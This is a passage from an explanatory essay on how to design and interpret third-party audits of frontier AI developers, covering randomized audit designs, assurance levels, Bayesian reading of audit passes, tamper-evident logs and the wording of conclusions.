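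But regulators are unlikely to excuse three developers at random, and neither the Illinois law nor the September accord provides for it. It is more realistic to randomize the order in which teams within one company are audited. If a developer has 12 product teams and the auditor examines three each quarter, there are 369,600 possible orders, so chance is much easier to rule out. According to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, groups in such a trial ideally don't know when their turn will come.

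Comparing teams would miss any effect the audit has on the whole company. If the chief executive reads the first findings and gives every reviewer more time, all 12 teams improve and the difference between them may be zero.

An embedded evaluator could instead choose at random which weeks to attend review meetings. Comparing logs from those weeks with logs from the other weeks would show how much the evaluator's presence matters. The comparison would be of little use for measuring reform, because people who learn something in an attended week still know it the week after.

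The auditor could also randomly split a list of ten topics, which might include release reviews, protection of model weights and monitoring of internal agents, and examine five closely this year and the other five next year. Researchers would use the logs to track all ten. However, staff might move from the unexamined topics to the examined ones. If the unexamined topics got 5 points worse and the examined ones 5 points better, the audit would appear to have an effect of 10 points, although the company would be no safer on average. Researchers should therefore report the change in each group as well as the difference between them.

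All these designs need suitable records. Brundage and colleagues want even their second-lowest level of audit to include samples of training and testing logs, release checklists, and records of decisions and of concerns that staff raised with managers. For the September accord, a baseline would ideally come from logs made before the companies knew auditors were coming. The logs must also have recorded the same things throughout, unlike the injury logs that inspectors ordered factories to improve.

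### Teams that talk to each other

Reviewers talk to each other, and some will sit on panels for both audited and unaudited teams. If the unaudited teams copy what they hear, the comparison will understate the audit's effect. In the invented example, suppose 3 of the 5 points attributed to the general trend came from this copying. The audit's lasting effect on the audited teams would then be 10 points, not 7.

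Chen and colleagues suggest ways to distinguish the effects of gossip about an audit from a general trend. Gossip can't affect anyone until the audit has been announced, whereas a general trend may start earlier and should also appear in organisations outside the study. Interviews can also help, but they are best left until the final sample has been taken. Researchers can reduce the effects of gossip by randomly assigning whole departments that share reviewers, though that leaves fewer units to compare.

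In the hospital safety study, the researchers chose the comparison hospitals afterwards and used existing case notes, so staff there couldn't have known that they were in a control group. An AI developer's logs would allow the same method, but choosing the comparison group afterwards means giving up random assignment.

### Is it fair to measure people secretly?

French and colleagues accept that researchers may sometimes have to withhold information, but only if the study has strong scientific merit and an ethics committee has approved the plan. Researchers should withhold as little as possible and disclose it as soon as they can.

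At a company, this could mean telling all staff that researchers will read some work records during the year, without saying which ones or when. That warning might change behaviour slightly, but it would apply equally to audited and unaudited teams. Managers should see only totals for groups of teams, and the company should agree in writing not to use the sampled records to discipline anyone. Staff would have good reason to ask for that promise after the dismissals at OpenAI.

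Researchers can also find something in a hidden sample that is too dangerous to keep secret. If they discover that a team is about to release a powerful model without any review, they can't wait six months to see whether the team improves. The researchers and the company need to agree beforehand which findings will be reported immediately, and to whom, even though reporting one could spoil the experiment.

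## How should audits be designed and their results read?

Most people who rely on an audit will have no hidden sample or comparison group, only a report that the developer passed. How much they should believe it depends on how closely the auditor looked and how easily a developer with poor practices could have got the same result.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At the lower two levels, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but probably not fraud. At the higher two, the auditor also tries to rule out deliberate deception.

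| Level | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled areas are typical | Sloppy safety work; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
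| AAL-3, high | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Very little, since the company may cheat whenever it can | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

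Brundage and colleagues based their dates for the top two levels on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. They very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

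An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks and focuses on one AI system. The auditor tests the model, reads the documents the company supplies and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. The auditor might notice that the release forms omit something the policy requires, but cannot find gaps between documents and practice at this level. If reviewers sign the forms without reading the test results, the auditor won't know, and a developer could get a clean AAL-1 report even if its release policy had no effect on its work.

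At AAL-2 the auditor spends months at the company, repeats some of its tests, reads records of release decisions, and asks staff in several departments how they make those decisions in practice. That should be enough to discover that reviewers get the results an hour before they sign, provided the auditor examines release reviews. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic seems closest to this level in depth, though it addressed a much narrower question.

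An AAL-3 auditor stays for years, can examine any decision, and reviews the major ones as the company makes them. AAL-4 adds several independently chosen audit teams, checks on the computing hardware, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think this level might eventually be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

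The levels rank audits by how much dishonesty they can withstand, but an observation effect can mislead an auditor even when the company is honest. Regular unannounced inspections would help, but they appear only at AAL-4. At AAL-2, a secret sample of past releases is a cheap partial substitute.

A high level doesn't make up for a narrow scope either. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an auditor can be right about everything they examined and wrong about the company:

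- The auditor examines the best-known product, while a riskier model is in use internally.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Each component is safe by itself, but the system built from them isn't.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that hold the model weights aren't.

Legislators can also define an audit's scope too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's law on hiring software, which appears to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

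### What a pass proves

Suppose half of all developers have sound release reviews. Sound developers pass the audit 95% of the time, and unsound ones pass 30% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a developer is sound, given that it passed:

P(sound | pass) = P(sound) × P(pass | sound) / [P(sound) × P(pass | sound) + P(unsound) × P(pass | unsound)]

= 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%

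If unsound developers learn to game the audit and pass 80% of the time, the answer drops to 54%, hardly better than the 50% one would have assumed without an audit. The same results are easier to see with 200 imaginary developers, 100 of each kind:

| | Without gaming | With gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Sound developers that pass | 95 | 95 |
| Unsound developers that pass | 30 | 80 |
| Chance that a developer that passes is sound | 95/125 = 76% | 95/175 = 54% |
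| Chance that a developer that fails is unsound | 70/75 = 93% | 20/25 = 80% |

A failure is stronger evidence than a pass in both columns, because sound developers rarely fail. But gaming also makes a failure less conclusive. Five sound developers fail through bad luck in either case, and they make up one in 15 failures without gaming but one in five with it, because gaming lets most of the unsound developers that would have failed pass. Sound developers therefore have their own reason to want an audit that is hard to game.

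A pass is informative only if sound developers pass more often than unsound ones. Suppose an AAL-1 auditor reads developers' release policies, and developers that ignore their policies write them just as well as developers that follow them. Both kinds pass equally often, so if the probability that a developer follows its policy was 50% before the audit, it is still 50% after a pass.

The calculation becomes more complicated when the audit also improves developers. Say 40 of the 100 unsound developers fix their reviews when they hear that an auditor is coming, and the other 60 neither reform nor game the audit. There are now 140 sound developers, of which 133 pass, and 18 of the remaining 60 pass as well:

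sound now, given a pass = 133/151 = 88%

sound without the audit, given a pass = 95/151 = 63%

The audit has made a pass better evidence of how these developers work now, but worse evidence of how they would have worked without it. An insurer covering next year can use the 88% if the reforms last, while a regulator assessing a model released before anyone mentioned an audit should use the 63%. If the 40 developers improved only during the audit, the 88% applies to that period and the 63% to the rest of the year.

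These pass rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If the two often disagree, at least one is unreliable, but if they agree, they may both be right or the same trick may have fooled them both.

### Records nobody had a reason to improve

Records from before an audit was announced are some of the best evidence of how a developer works when it isn't being audited, but asking the developer to preserve them reveals that an audit is coming. A permanent record-keeping rule, in a contract or a law, solves this problem because it applies whether or not anyone is planning an audit.

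This evidence can easily disappear. If one of the companies in the September accord deletes internal messages after 90 days, it will lose the last ones from before the accord by 28 December, three days before its deadline for hiring an external auditor.

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the records. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an entry from March, its code changes, and so does every code after it. An auditor who receives the latest code each week can recalculate the chain and detect the change, but can't detect an entry that was false from the start. Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident logging of a company's whole infrastructure under AAL-4, but a log of who opened the test results, and when, would be a much smaller job.

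Keeping more records has drawbacks. Stored messages can leak, and courts can order a company to hand them over, so its lawyers will probably want to keep fewer. Reviewers may also write less candidly if they know an auditor could read every message.

### Criteria and tests held in reserve

An auditor can publish a standard without revealing every sign it will look for. For example, a standard might give reviewers a week with the test results. If the developer knew that the auditor would check when reviewers first opened the files, it could use a short script to open every file a week early, even if no one read them.

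Some developers will meet the standard in a way the auditor didn't expect, for example by having reviewers read the results on paper. Developers therefore need a chance to explain before the auditor decides.

If a criterion is hidden, the auditor could also invent it after seeing the evidence. Scientists guard against this by pre-registration, which means recording their questions, measures and standards of success before they know the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration for audits too, but they also want auditors to be free to pursue problems that come up along the way. Auditors should therefore report which checks they added later. To keep the criteria hidden during the audit, the auditor could leave a sealed copy with a regulator and let the developer read it afterwards.

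Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise that, without permission, they won't look at, keep or train on the questions auditors use to test their models. They suggest that auditors add "canary data" to the tests, distinctive material that later helps show whether a model has trained on them. A simple canary is a random string of characters. If a model can complete the string, the test material probably got into its training data.

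Changing the tests each year makes a second pass more informative. In the example without gaming, a developer that passes two independent audits has a 91% chance of being sound, up from 76% after one:

0.95² / (0.95² + 0.30²) = 91%

If the second audit repeats the first one's questions, an unsound developer that passed the first will probably pass the second too, so the second adds little. In practice, no two audits of the same company are fully independent, so 91% is the upper limit here.

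New tests are expensive to write and make it hard to compare results between years, so an auditor might keep 30 of 100 questions and replace the rest. If a model gains 15 points on the old questions and three on unseen questions of similar difficulty, the smaller gain is the better estimate of its improvement.

### Publishing findings and going back

Brundage and colleagues expect developers to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes, which is one reason most of their examples of audit conclusions are favourable. METR publishes its review before and after corrections, which keeps the original findings on record.

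That is right for real faults. But if the auditor has misread a log, they should remove the finding before publication, because readers tend to remember an accusation longer than its withdrawal.

Immediate publication would sometimes be dangerous. If an auditor finds a way to steal model weights, a detailed report would help thieves until the company fixes the flaw. The auditor could publish the date and severity of the finding first and the details after the repair. A company may also give an auditor less access if it knows that its faults will stay on record, and this is probably the most serious drawback while access remains voluntary.

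Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has acted on a finding. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports. Of these findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company.

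The study counted a response only if the company published a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The 86% counted as having no response may therefore include problems that companies fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator. Of the 211 findings that the study could follow up, 40 had some use in government policy, and only one case involved binding action.

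A public list of findings would help readers tell whether a company had fixed a problem without announcing it or had not fixed it at all. For each finding, the list could give the date, the severity, the company's response, and whether anyone independent had confirmed that the fix worked. Confirming this requires the auditor to return after the fix. The Belfer Center study also concludes that formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, like those in other industries, could make companies respond more consistently.

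The follow-up visit needn't repeat the whole audit. If the first visit found that reviewers had too little time, the auditor can ask for the file logs six months later and check only whether reviewers now have enough. A narrower check takes less work, but it can miss problems in the areas it leaves out, and a company that knows what will be rechecked will look after those items.

Audit results should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse or be reviewed when one of them changes significantly. There is no agreed definition of a significant change. Reviewing every update would take up nearly all of auditors' time, but reviewing only new models would let a company make large changes between them without review. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly checks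 of things that change slowly, such as management, extra reviews after events such as a release, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

### Should the auditor help with the repairs?

An auditor who finds a fault often knows how to fix it, and the company may want to hire them to do so. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. A firm that redesigns a company's release reviews and then audits them is assessing its own work. It may also go easier on a client that could buy more advice.

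Even an impartial auditor who gives advice before measuring will end up describing a company that has already had help.

There is nevertheless a good case for combining the roles. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members, which are AI developers, use outside assessors. A review of the design of a company's safety tests is most useful early, while the company can still change them. When an assessor examines the whole argument for a model's safety, repeated exchanges with the developer help clear up complicated points, as METR's exchanges with Anthropic did.

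Few people have the necessary expertise, so keeping the best ones out of repairs could leave the work to less skilled people. Auditors who work with several companies can also pass on good practices without revealing anyone's secrets. Some faults are too dangerous to leave unrepaired for the sake of a clean measurement.

The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that benefit from expert help and may prefer a helpful assessor to a critical one, but its report usefully separates two kinds of work. In confirmation, an assessor checks whether the company's tests and conclusions are sound. In what the report calls supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or labour that the company lacks, for example by designing a test. An assessor who has helped the company with a test shouldn't also be the one who checks it.

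Most of the conflict goes away if the auditor collects the evidence and records a dated finding before discussing repairs. Someone who had no part in the repairs should check them later. If an emergency forces the auditor to speak up earlier, the auditor should note in the report when that happened and which results it may have affected.

The auditor can still recommend improvements, and Brundage and colleagues think every audit report should. For example, an auditor can tell a company that its reviewers need more time and let the company work out how to provide it. An auditor who writes the new timetable is consulting, and should leave the next audit of the reviews to a colleague or, better, another firm.

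Having different people test a model and help to fix it takes more time and money, and it isn't always worth it. A small developer with no safety staff may gain more from one expert who does both than from two who aren't allowed to talk to each other. Using one expert is reasonable if the developer wants help and nobody else relies on the test results. Once an insurer or regulator relies on them, someone independent needs to do the testing.

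### Wording the conclusion

The statement "the company's release reviews are sound" could mean at least three different things. It could refer to the written policy, to what staff did during the audit, or to what they would have done without one. Each needs different evidence and different wording:

| What the conclusion describes | Evidence it needs | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of a document | The document | "The release policy of 3 March gives reviewers enough time and the power to stop a release. We did not check whether staff follow it." |
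| Practice under audit | Observation and records from the audit period | "Reviewers read the test results before both releases in November. They knew we were checking." |
| Unaudited practice | Records from before the announcement, and ideally a comparison group | "Logs from before the company knew of the audit suggest that reviewers read the test results for five of ten releases." |

The last example is about the past. The auditor can only estimate how the company would be working today without an audit, and should say so and give a range.

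Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for AAL-1 in which the auditor spent three weeks testing a system through an API and saw no sign that it could be relied on to help with new kinds of cyberattack. (Testing through an API means that the auditor could send questions to the model but not look inside it.) The conclusion includes the auditor's time and access, but not how likely the auditor was to find such an ability if the model had it. In the Bayes example, that likelihood determines whether an unsound developer passes 30% or 80% of the time. Auditors will rarely have an exact figure, but they can say which faults they would probably have caught and which they could easily have missed.

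Their AAL-2 example is a conclusion that the company followed its release procedure for one deployment. A reader would also want to know whether the team knew in advance that the auditor would check that deployment. If it did, the conclusion describes how the team works when it expects an audit, and provides little evidence about the other releases.

The report should also list what the auditor didn't examine and why, since running out of time is very different from being refused access. Brundage and colleagues think that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could improve its report by withholding the worst evidence. They also think the company should be able to take the dispute to arbitration.

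Many people will read only the company's summary of an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor confirm in writing that the summary is fair. Putting the main limitation in the same sentence as the finding, as in "reviewers followed the policy in November, while we were watching", also helps, because the company would have to cut the auditor's sentence to leave the limitation out.
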